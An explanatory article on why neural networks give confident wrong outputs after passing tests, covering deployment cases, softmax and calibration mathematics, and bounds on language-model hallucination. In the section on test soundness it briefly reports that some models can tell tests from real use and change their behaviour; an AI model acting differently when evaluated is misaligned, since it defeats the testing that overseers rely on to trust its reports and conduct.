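# Confident false outputs in deployed neural networks: how failures that pass testing surface in use

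## What a confident false output is, and what passing a test is meant to show

A confident false output is an output of an artificial neural network that is wrong and carries no sign of doubt. Neural networks are programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which engineers fit to examples instead of writing rules by hand. They are used to sort photographs, monitor security footage, sharpen images and generate text for chatbots and search tools. Developers test them before release, and a network that reaches the public has normally scored well, but wrong outputs still occur in use. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots gave false information about fake content and false claims circulating online, both before and after the charity had written about them.

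### Three cases

In January 2026 US immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, in Minneapolis. Video of the moment was blurry, and someone used an AI tool to sharpen a frame. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compared the result with the footage. The general shapes matched, but a kneeling agent had lost head and hands, a leg had blended into a gun on the ground, and the sole of a boot looked like a jagged rock. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, added that the asphalt did not match the road in the videos, which had dirt and snow on it. Thousands of people shared the picture. Senator Dick Durbin displayed it on the floor of the US Senate, according to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality'* (2026), and a spokesperson later said that staff had not noticed the alteration. The picture also led some social media users to claim that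 Pretti was holding a weapon, but verified footage showed that he was holding a phone.

On 20 October 2025 Omnilert, a system that searches school camera footage for guns, wrongly flagged a student named Taki Allen at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police handcuffed and searched Allen and found only a bag of crisps, as Tsui and Sottile reported in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025). According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17 the principal, who had missed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. The Banner reported that a state inspector later concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand had set off the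 alert. The company had blamed the lighting on the bag, among other problems with the image. Whichever explanation is right, the network's mistake led to harm only because the principal acted on an alert that safety staff had already cancelled.

On 24 October 2025, West Midlands Police gave a safety advisory group in Birmingham a written report on the risks of letting Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters attend a football match at Aston Villa. The report stated that the club had last played in the UK against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but there was no such match. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that one interviewee traced the sentence to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, although the chief constable had said that the force used no AI in preparing the report. On 16 October the group had already advised against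 admitting the fans, so the invented match cannot have caused that first decision. However, the group's chair meant to rely on the written report to reconsider the question. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concluded that the force had failed to do even basic checks on the information it received, some of which AI had generated.

### How a network turns an input into an output

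Training begins with a network whose adjustable numbers, called weights, have random values. Engineers feed it an example, such as a photograph labeled "dog". The network computes an output from the pixel values by multiplying and adding, and a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the right answer. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. The training program moves every weight a little in that direction, then repeats the process with more examples. After enough rounds, the outputs fit the examples well, though nobody has written down what a dog looks like.

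A network that classifies images computes a score for each possible label. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the scores for an object are 4 for "phone", 1 for "gun" and 0 for "bag". The probabilities are then 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Many detectors send an alert whenever the probability for the target object is above a threshold.

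Language models work in much the same way, except that the "labels" are all the words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary. The model assigns each one a probability of coming next, and the surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the first and largest stage of training, the right answer is whatever word came next in a huge body of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts this with sorting labelled photographs, since nobody has marked the sentences "true" or "false". The model learns the patterns of fluent writing, and true sentences usually look like plausible false ones. Later stages of training, on sample conversations and graded answers, reduce the falsehoods but do not eliminate them.

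Engineers commonly train image generators by adding random noise to pictures and having the network estimate that noise. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written request or another picture. It can generate every part of the new image from scratch, including parts the user wanted left alone. A police officer in Westbrook, Maine, used ChatGPT to add the department's badge to a photograph of seized drugs. The app also altered the packaging, KEYT reported, and nobody in the department noticed before the picture went online.

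A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, so fitting them is not evidence of skill. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training as a held-out test set. With the weights frozen, they run the network on each of these examples and count the errors to estimate how often it will be wrong on new inputs. Where many outputs would be acceptable, as with a summary or a picture, a person or another program has to grade them.

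### The definition and its edges

A "confident" output can be one to which the model assigns a high probability, such as the 93.6% above, or one that is worded assertively, with no "probably" or "I am not sure". An output can be confident in one sense but not the other. OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of their co-authors, and got three different dates, all wrong. The changing answers suggest that the model gave no single date a high probability, yet it stated each one without hedging.

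Chatbot users seldom see the probabilities, so a text answer has to express any doubt in its wording. A label can't be hedged this way, so users have to judge doubt from its probability. They can do this only if the product displays the probability and it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given at 80% are right.

Precise detail makes assertive wording more persuasive. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking the chatbot Claude to summarise a study of poetry workshops on environmental change. According to the summary, the study had proved that poetry improves memory by 27%, but the study had not looked at memory. Illingworth caught the error only from having written the paper, and remarks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel checked. The exact date of the West Ham match may have had the same effect on readers.

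The terms "hallucination" and "confabulation" overlap with "confident false output". A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model, or an image detail with no basis in the input, so the Kenwood alert was not a hallucination in this sense. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US government's standards institute, instead uses "confabulation" for false content that a generative system presents confidently, and for outputs that depart from the prompt or contradict earlier statements. Some of those NIST consulted reasonably objected that "hallucination" attributes human traits to software, but the word is still widely used.

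A confident false output need not be a lie. A liar means to deceive, whereas the definition here depends only on the output and how it compares with the facts. Nor does it require an attacker. People can craft inputs to make a network fail, but nobody at Kenwood was trying to fool a camera. And it differs from an ordinary software bug, where the code departs from what its programmers intended and they can find the faulty line and correct it. A network can carry out every multiplication correctly and still give the wrong label. (Bugs in the software around a network can produce false outputs too.)

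A correct guess is a harder case. If a model has no information about someone's birthday and answers "September 10", it will be right about once in 365 times. That correct answer is not a false output, even though it was a guess. But it earns a point on the test, and guessing this way produces about 364 confident errors for every correct answer. A tester who wants to predict confident false outputs therefore has to account for lucky answers too.

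A false answer with a hedge, such as "I think they played West Ham in 2023, but check this", is an error, but it falls outside the definition because the reader receives the doubt along with the claim. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes does not have this effect, because it appears under true and false answers alike and doesn't help readers tell them apart. The Kenwood alert is a borderline case. Omnilert's makers told CNN that the process had "functioned as intended", since the system exists to pass possible threats to human reviewers. For the reviewers, the alert was a request for a second look, but the principal, who enlarged the image on a phone and overlooked the cancellation, took it for a report of a gun.

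### From development to release

Developers usually check a network in several ways. They first run offline tests on stored examples, including the held-out set, with no users involved. Stress tests each examine one condition the developers expect in use, such as blur, a new camera or questions in another language. If the results are good enough, many companies begin with a canary release, in which a small share of users gets the new version while engineers compare its error reports and complaints with those of the old one. The engineers can quickly withdraw the new version if something looks wrong. After full release, developers continue to monitor the network through logs, user reports and spot checks of outputs.

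These later checks work best on failures that produce a clear signal, such as an error message after a crash or a slow reply in the timing logs. A fluent sentence about a match that never took place produces no such signal, so somebody has to know or look up the facts to recognize the failure. Catching these errors therefore depends heavily on the tests before release.

### The argument from test to use

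The decision to release a network often rests solely on the argument that it passed the test and so will rarely fail in use. That conclusion follows only if five premises hold.

1. The score counts the failure: whatever would count as a failure in use also lowers the test score.
2. The test is sound: its answer key is right, the network has not seen the answers in training, and it behaves under test as it does elsewhere.
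3. There are enough cases for the measured error rate to lie close to the true one, and for failures that are rare but serious to show up.
4. Inputs in use resemble the test inputs.
5. The system served is the system tested.

If one of them fails, the network may still be reliable, but the test score is no longer a good reason to think so.

An accuracy score doesn't separate wrong answers from declined questions, so a model with a lower score can be the better choice for avoiding confident false outputs. OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, show this. Its o4-mini model answered 24% of the questions correctly, and a newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and declined to answer 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% and declined 52%.

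It has become harder to assume that a test is sound. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, an AAP press release, reports that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit. It also reports that hallucinations have become less common.

Test data can stop resembling real use even when the network stays the same, because the world changes. For example, an answer that matched the test's answer key in spring can be wrong by autumn. This is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the test data and real use in the inputs or their correct answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reliance on outdated information as an example of a fault that may appear only in real use, which makes testing before release inadequate for detecting it.

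A deployed product like Copilot includes more than a language model. The police interviewee described using it to run a search, and an assistant that searches also depends on the search results and on the instructions its makers give the model. Testing the model alone covers only part of this system.

### What the mathematics guarantees

When the premises do hold, there is a real guarantee, and it is a strong one. Suppose that developers draw n test cases independently from the same distribution that inputs in use will come from, and that they fixed the network before looking at the test. Write p for the true error rate and p̂ for the share of test cases that the network gets wrong. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 then limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

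P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 cases, that is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. So if the network gets 3% of 10,000 test cases wrong, its developers can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is between about 1.6% and 4.4%. The 95% means that if many test sets were drawn this way, at least 95 in 100 would give a measured rate within the margin of the true rate.

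The formula does not depend on the network's size, its design or the task, so held-out testing works even for systems that nobody fully understands. Halving the margin takes four times as many test cases. Choosing the best of several networks on the same test set widens the margin. For 1,000 networks, all fixed beforehand, a margin that covers all of them at once is about 2.3 points.

The guarantee covers average accuracy over all inputs. If photographs taken at night make up 1% of the total, a network that fails on every one of them loses only one percentage point. The average also counts all errors equally, so a hedged mistake about a song title counts as much as a confident mistake about a gun.

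Heavy use can also produce regular false alarms even when the error rate is very low. The inspector in the Kenwood case counted 9,500 cameras in the district's schools. If the software examined one frame per second from each camera for ten hours a day, it would process 342 million frames daily, and a false alarm rate of one in 100 million would still produce three or four false alarms a day. A margin of 1.4 points has no bearing on rates that small.

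Above all, the inequality covers only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test set. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, Moldovan, Adlam and colleagues (2020) found that a single training procedure can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. They found this in medical imaging, language processing and several other fields.

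## Why a network can be sure and wrong

An accuracy score measures how often a network's top label is right, but not how much probability the network gave that label. Two networks that make the same mistakes on a test get the same score, even if one gives its wrong labels a probability of 55% and the other 99%. Only the second produces confident false outputs, in the sense of wrong labels with high probability. Networks give wrong labels high probability partly because of the formula that produces the probabilities and partly because of training.

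### Probabilities that must add up to one

For K labels with scores z₁ to z_K, the softmax formula is:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

The denominator is the sum of all the numerators, so the probabilities always add up to one. In the earlier example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 for "phone", "gun" and "bag" became 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Suppose the camera films an umbrella, which fits none of the labels, and the scores are −6, −9 and −10. All three scores are very low, but the probabilities are the same as before, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, and subtracting 10 from each score doesn't change those differences. The 93.6% means only that "phone" fits far better than "gun" or "bag", so the network can produce it even when none of the labels fits.

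Engineers can add a fourth label, "other", but the network then needs training examples of other things, and nobody can collect them all.

### Training continues after the label is right

Most classifiers learn by minimising a loss called cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label:

L = −ln(p_correct)

If the object is a phone, a probability of 93.6% gives a loss of 0.066. The label is already right, but training can still lower the loss by spreading the scores further apart. Doubling them to 8, 2 and 0 raises the probability to 99.7% and cuts the loss to 0.003. Tripling them gives 99.99% and a loss of about 0.0001. The loss would reach zero only if the gap between the scores were infinite, so each further round of training on this photograph pushes the winning score up a little.

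Training rewards a network for putting more probability on the correct label. With unlimited data, this would do no harm. If the network put 99% on labels that were right only 90% of the time, its errors on the other 10% would add heavily to the loss, and training would bring its probabilities back down. But a large network can fit nearly all of its training examples, so it is rarely wrong on them and training has few errors with which to correct its overconfidence.

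In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed the effect in a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, a standard task called CIFAR-100. Late in training, the cross-entropy on test photographs got worse even as the share of wrong labels fell from 29% to 27%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

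### Measuring the gap

Written as a formula, calibration means that for every probability p:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

To estimate how far a network falls short, researchers sort its test answers into groups by confidence. They compare the average confidence in each group with the accuracy, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE. With n answers in total and n_m of them in group m:

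ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here is an invented test of 100 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 70–90% | 30 | 80% | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 42 | 84% | 12 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 9 points. This network is overconfident because its average confidence is 84% and its accuracy is 75%. The ECE depends somewhat on where the groups begin and end, so a difference of a point or so between two studies means little.

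### Image classifiers since 2017

Guo and colleagues compared the 110-layer network with a five-layer design from the 1990s. The newer network was more accurate, but its ECE was 16.5 points, compared with 4.9 for the older one. Networks tended to be worse calibrated if they were deeper, wider, or trained with a weaker penalty on large weights, though the researchers did not claim to have shown the cause.

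They also found a cheap correction, temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number T before softmax:

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out examples. With T = 2, the scores 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability drops from 93.6% to 73.6%. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number never changes which is highest, so the labels and accuracy stay the same. An accuracy test therefore gives the same result for the badly calibrated network and the corrected one, so the first premise, that the test score counts the failure, is false here.

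Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image classifiers in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and found that some of the most accurate, including the then new vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated. These findings do not support what many researchers had inferred from the 2017 result, that larger and more accurate networks would be increasingly overconfident.

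Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that a still newer generation of networks gives probabilities that are too low. One of them, ConvNeXt, correctly labelled 86.2% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of web pictures in 1,000 classes. Its ECE was 9.4 points, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6. The pattern did not hold on four sets of medical images, where networks of the older convolutional type were better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation. Developers therefore have to measure a network's calibration on the kind of data they care about, because they can't infer it from the network's age, its accuracy or its results on web photographs.

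### Near-certainty far from the training data

All these measurements used inputs for which one of the labels was correct. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a common kind of classifier makes predictions with almost total confidence on inputs very unlike anything in its training data. The proof covers networks built from multiplication, addition and the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

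1. As long as the same ReLUs output zero, the whole network amounts to one linear formula. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with its own formula.
2. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line cannot leave one and come back to it later. Since there are finitely many, the line eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
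3. Inside that last region, the score for label k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are fixed. Plotted against α, each score is a straight line.
4. Unless two labels tie for the steepest slope, one score pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
5. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the leading label's probability approaches 100%.

Suppose two labels' scores start equal and rise with α at slopes of 0.3 and 0.1. At α = 10, the first label leads by 2 and its probability is 88%. At α = 50, it leads by 10 and its probability is 99.995%. Temperature scaling only delays this rise in confidence. With T = 2, the input has to go twice as far to reach the same probability.

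The theorem does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image cannot be scaled up forever. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles, by feeding it random noise multiplied by a growing factor. The median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence was only 8.1. When they forced the pixels back into the permitted range, the classifier still gave 99.9% of these noise images a confidence above 95%.

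Another comparison in the same paper is closer to what happens in use. The classifier's average confidence was 95% on its own test photographs and 80% on photographs of house numbers, none of which showed an animal or a vehicle. The researchers then trained a network to give low confidence on noise, and average confidence on the house numbers fell to 26%. But on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data, it stayed at 76%.

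*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose probability provably overtakes the others as the input moves away from the training data. This solves the problem for extreme inputs such as scaled-up noise, but the theorem doesn't cover inputs much closer to the training data, such as an image of an umbrella in front of a school camera.

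### Calibration when conditions change

Inputs can also start to differ from the test data while still belonging to one of the labels, for example when a lens gets dirty (a later section covers the types of shift). In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of distortion, including blur, to standard test photographs at five strengths each. As the distortions grew stronger, confidence fell more slowly than accuracy, and the ECE rose.

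On the 80 distorted versions of CIFAR-10, the median ECE was 12.7 points for an ordinary network and 4.9 after temperature scaling. On the worst quarter of the versions, it was at least 28.8 points before scaling and 18.0 after. Developers of a real product would also choose T on clean pictures, since those are what they have before release. An ensemble, which averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks, did better, with a median of 3.7 points and at least 11.0 on the worst quarter.

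Ovadia and colleagues also tested classifiers that sort DNA sequences into ten classes of bacteria, and included test sequences from classes that were not in the training data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

Later work revises part of this. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration decays more slowly in newer designs, and Hekler and colleagues found that it can even improve. When they moved from ImageNet to a newly collected set of similar photographs, the ECE of three recent networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while that of older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1. The improvement was partly luck, because the recent networks started out underconfident and the new photographs lowered their accuracy more than their confidence, which partly offset the underconfidence. A network that started out well calibrated would have become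 overconfident.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with realistic changes in the data, such as mammograms from a different scanner. Classifiers adapted from foundation models (large networks already trained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Ensembles also improved calibration.

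### Three ways to measure a language model's confidence

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or word fragments, but the same correct answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability among them. A low probability for any one of them may reflect uncertainty about phrasing more than uncertainty about the city.

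Researchers therefore measure confidence in several ways. Token confidence combines the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Stated confidence is the percentage the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. Agreement is the share of answers that have the same meaning when the model is asked the same question repeatedly. The chatbot that gave three different dates for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday would have scored low on agreement.

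Studies disagree on whether token confidence or stated confidence is better, and Kim and Kang (2026) found one reason in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they measured the token probabilities. Average token confidence was 15% when the answer followed the bare question and 73% when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

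They also measured how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% by chance. Changing the prompt raised this rate from 57% to 76% for token confidence but left it at 70% for stated confidence. A developer choosing between the two measures would therefore have picked stated confidence with the first prompt but token confidence with the second.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers has the best theoretical support as a measure of confidence, at least for base models, which have gone through only the first stage of training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. When 70% of a base model's answers agreed, the most common answer was right about 70% of the time.

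The explanation starts with a miscalibrated model. Suppose that when 70% of its answers to a question agree, the majority answer is right only 60% of the time. Making that answer slightly less probable would lower the training loss, and long training should already have made such an easy improvement. The adjustment has to begin with the first token, so it is possible only if the answer can already be predicted from the model's internal state at that point. The theory therefore does not cover problems that take many steps of reasoning. When base models reasoned step by step through maths problems, they were badly calibrated, but in the direction of underconfidence. The most common answer was nearly always right but made up only a weak plurality of the answers.

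### What later training does to confidence

Chatbot users rarely use a base model. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one small model: the base, one trained further on sample conversations, and one also trained on preferences between pairs of answers. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the third was much too confident. Training on sample conversations uses cross-entropy, which penalises probabilities that do not match the observed frequencies. Preference training favours the preferred answer without that penalty.

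Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured how later training and the chat format affect accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) in six openly available models. They used multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single token (A, B, C or D), so a model can't word the same answer in different ways. Together, later training and the chat format raised accuracy by about 5 points and ECE by 15.8 points on average. In the largest Gemma 3 model they tested, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.5%, while ECE rose from 10.3 points to 24.5.

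The researchers also showed the models identical answers, sometimes as their own replies and sometimes as suggestions from the user. Confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how they measured it. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence reduces the overconfidence without retraining.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and a program rewards the good ones, can also do damage. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a wild guess costs nothing (the next section takes up this incentive). *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adds a penalty for misplaced confidence, the Brier score. If the model states a confidence q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. For an answer with a true chance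 p of being right, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The derivative of the average penalty with respect to the stated confidence q is 2(q − p), where p is the true chance of being correct, so the penalty is lowest when q equals p. If the true chance is 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%. Models trained with this penalty kept their accuracy and became much better calibrated, including on kinds of questions outside their training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also reports that calibration training turned most of a model's errors into low-confidence errors.

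This training helps reduce confident false outputs, but it has gaps. According to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models trained this way still stated nearly the same confidence on easy and hard problems. Their accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but their average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a network often contains information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. A simple linear readout of a model's internal activity gave a well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy, but the direction in that activity that encoded the estimate was almost unrelated to the direction that encoded stated confidence.

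The strongest recent models are fairly well calibrated on some tests. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was 6.7 points for GPT-5 at its standard setting and 6.9 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 34.4 for the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester did better than any of them. On a task of filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found an ECE of 12 or 13 points for the three best-calibrated models and more than 20 for all the others.

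A network with good averages can also make confident mistakes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) looked only at the wrong answers that question-answering systems from six labs gave when the evidence was buried. Of the 167 wrong answers that came with a confidence figure, 120 had a confidence of 80 or more out of 100, and only 15 had a confidence below 50.

The widest gap between stated confidence and success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of settling each of 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it settled 10.3% of the conjectures. The estimates were still somewhat informative, because they tended to be higher for the conjectures it settled.

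### Recalibration corrects averages

Developers have good reason to recalibrate a network before release. Recalibrating with a single number can cut calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3. Someone who sees 84% confidence instead of 96% is more likely to check the answer, and a hospital can set a sensible threshold for passing cases to a doctor.

Developers could bring the ECE in the invented table to zero by replacing the 96% in the bottom row with 84% and the 80% in the middle row with 70%. But the network would still give eight wrong answers in the bottom row, each marked 84%, just like the 42 right ones. The correction uses only the group's average, so it can't separate the wrong answers from the right ones. In an extreme case that Ovadia and colleagues point out, a system that attaches the overall average, here 75%, to every answer is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors.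 Similarly, dividing every chance that ChatGPT stated for the conjectures by six would make the average almost exactly right but wouldn't improve their ranking.

To catch mistakes, a system has to give wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Temperature scaling cannot do this in a detector with two labels, "gun" and "no gun", because it leaves the camera frames in the same order when ranked by score. If a crisp bag scored higher than a real gun before scaling, it still does afterwards, so any threshold low enough to trigger an alert for the gun will also trigger one for the bag.

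Recalibration also depends on the data developers use for it. Hekler and colleagues applied several standard corrections to a recent image network called EVA, using undistorted pictures. On heavily distorted pictures, every correction left EVA worse calibrated than it was without correction. Temperature scaling added 1.8 points of calibration error at the second-highest distortion level and 3.4 at the highest. Roschewitz and colleagues got better results under changed conditions by mixing a few unrelated images into the data used for the correction. However, methods that improved calibration under changed conditions often made it worse on familiar data, so developers may have to choose which matters more before they know what their users will send.

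## Why language models state falsehoods instead of declining to answer

Unlike a gun detector, a language model can write "I don't know", yet chatbots often state a falsehood instead. In the technical paper behind OpenAI's account of hallucination, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang trace these falsehoods to the first stage of training, in which a base model learns from a huge body of text and will make errors even if every sentence in that text is true. Later training could teach the model to decline the questions it would get wrong, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for declining.

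### Writing a true sentence and recognising one

Kalai and colleagues prove that if a base model does badly at judging whether a given statement is valid, it must also make errors when it generates statements.

We divide all plausible strings of text into a set V of valid strings and a set E of errors. A base model gives each string x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E. We assume the training text contains no errors.

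The judging task, which the paper names Is-It-Valid, presents strings one at a time. Half come from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can act as the judge: it accepts a string if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. If err_iiv is the share of strings that this judge gets wrong, then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

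Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted strings and the total the training distribution assigns to them.

1. Valid strings and errors each make up half of the task. So 2 × err_iiv equals the share of errors that the judge accepts, a, plus the share of valid text that it rejects, b.
2. Every accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore generates accepted errors with a probability of at least a.
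3. The training distribution gives the rejected strings a total probability of b. The model's total for them differs by δ, so it is at least b − δ.
4. Some rejected strings are valid. But each has a probability of at most 1/|E| and there are no more than |V| of them, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|. The other rejected strings are errors.
5. Adding the accepted and rejected errors gives at least a + b − |V|/|E| − δ, which is the bound.

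Suppose a model has to state the birthdays of people who never appeared in its training text, and it never declines. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Because the model has no information about these birthdays, it gives every date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the correct ones, and is wrong about half of the strings it classifies. Since it accepts no dates, δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

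Spelling is at the other extreme because it follows patterns that a network can learn. A good model easily separates "greetings" from "greatings", so err_iiv is close to zero and the bound allows almost perfect spelling. This explains why a chatbot can misstate a date in a sentence with flawless grammar.

The bound is informative only if δ is small, and ordinary training keeps it small. If we multiply the model's probability for each string in A, the set of accepted strings, by a factor s and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one, the training loss becomes a function of s. Its slope at s = 1 is p̂(A) − p(A), where p is the training distribution, and δ is the size of that slope. A large δ would therefore mean that training had left an easy improvement unmade, which is unlikely for the reason given earlier for base models. A small δ is a weak form of calibration because it concerns only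 one threshold.

A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because it gives all its probability to declining, whereas the training text answers most questions. A base model learns to imitate that text, and people seldom write that they don't know someone's birthday.

### Facts that appear only once

A model cannot work out a birthday, dissertation title or case citation it has not seen, because such facts follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate on these arbitrary facts from the training data alone, using Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed.

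Suppose a training set contains ten statements of birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and two give the birthdays of two obscure people. Two of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. Turing's method uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. The
 reasoning is that a collection in which many names appear only once has probably missed many others.

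A model can memorise the birthdays of the two people who appear once in the training data, so its errors come from people who never appear, about whom it has no information. This is the basis for the paper's rule that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The exact theorem has correction terms. With N training examples and a singleton rate sr, it guarantees with a probability of at least 99% that

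err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/364 is about half a percentage point. The term with N matters more. With a million examples it is 11.8 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only 7.7%, less δ. With 100 million it falls to 1.5 points, and the guarantee is about 18%. With 10,000 examples the formula guarantees nothing.

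The paper also proves that a simple program can come close to the bound. The program memorises every answer in the training data, declines new questions as often as the training text does, and guesses uniformly at random on the rest. Its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate. Under the bound, better engineering can't push a calibrated model's errors on arbitrary facts much below the singleton rate unless the model gets more data or can look things up.

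### Where the assumptions may fail

Several assumptions make the bounds lower than real error rates. Real training text contains mistakes and conspiracy theories, which base models can repeat. Users ask questions that differ from those in the training text. The theorem on arbitrary facts assumes that each answer can be written in only one way, and according to the paper, errors should be more common when there are several.

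Other assumptions can make the bounds too high. The theorem treats the right answers as random and independent, but many real facts are partly predictable. A person's name may suggest a country and a decade of birth, which would help with a question about nationality but not with an exact birthday. Also, δ is small only for a model whose training resembles the first stage. Preference training can worsen calibration, as the earlier comparison of base and chat models showed, so the bound is much less informative for a finished chatbot. In principle, later training could raise δ in a useful way, by teaching the model to decline where its training text would have continued with an answer.

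The theory also does not account for how severe an error is. A biography with one wrong date and an entirely invented biography each count as one error. The paper's definition of a valid answer depends only on the question and the reply, so if a user asks about "phones" and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones may be wrong for that user but still count as valid.

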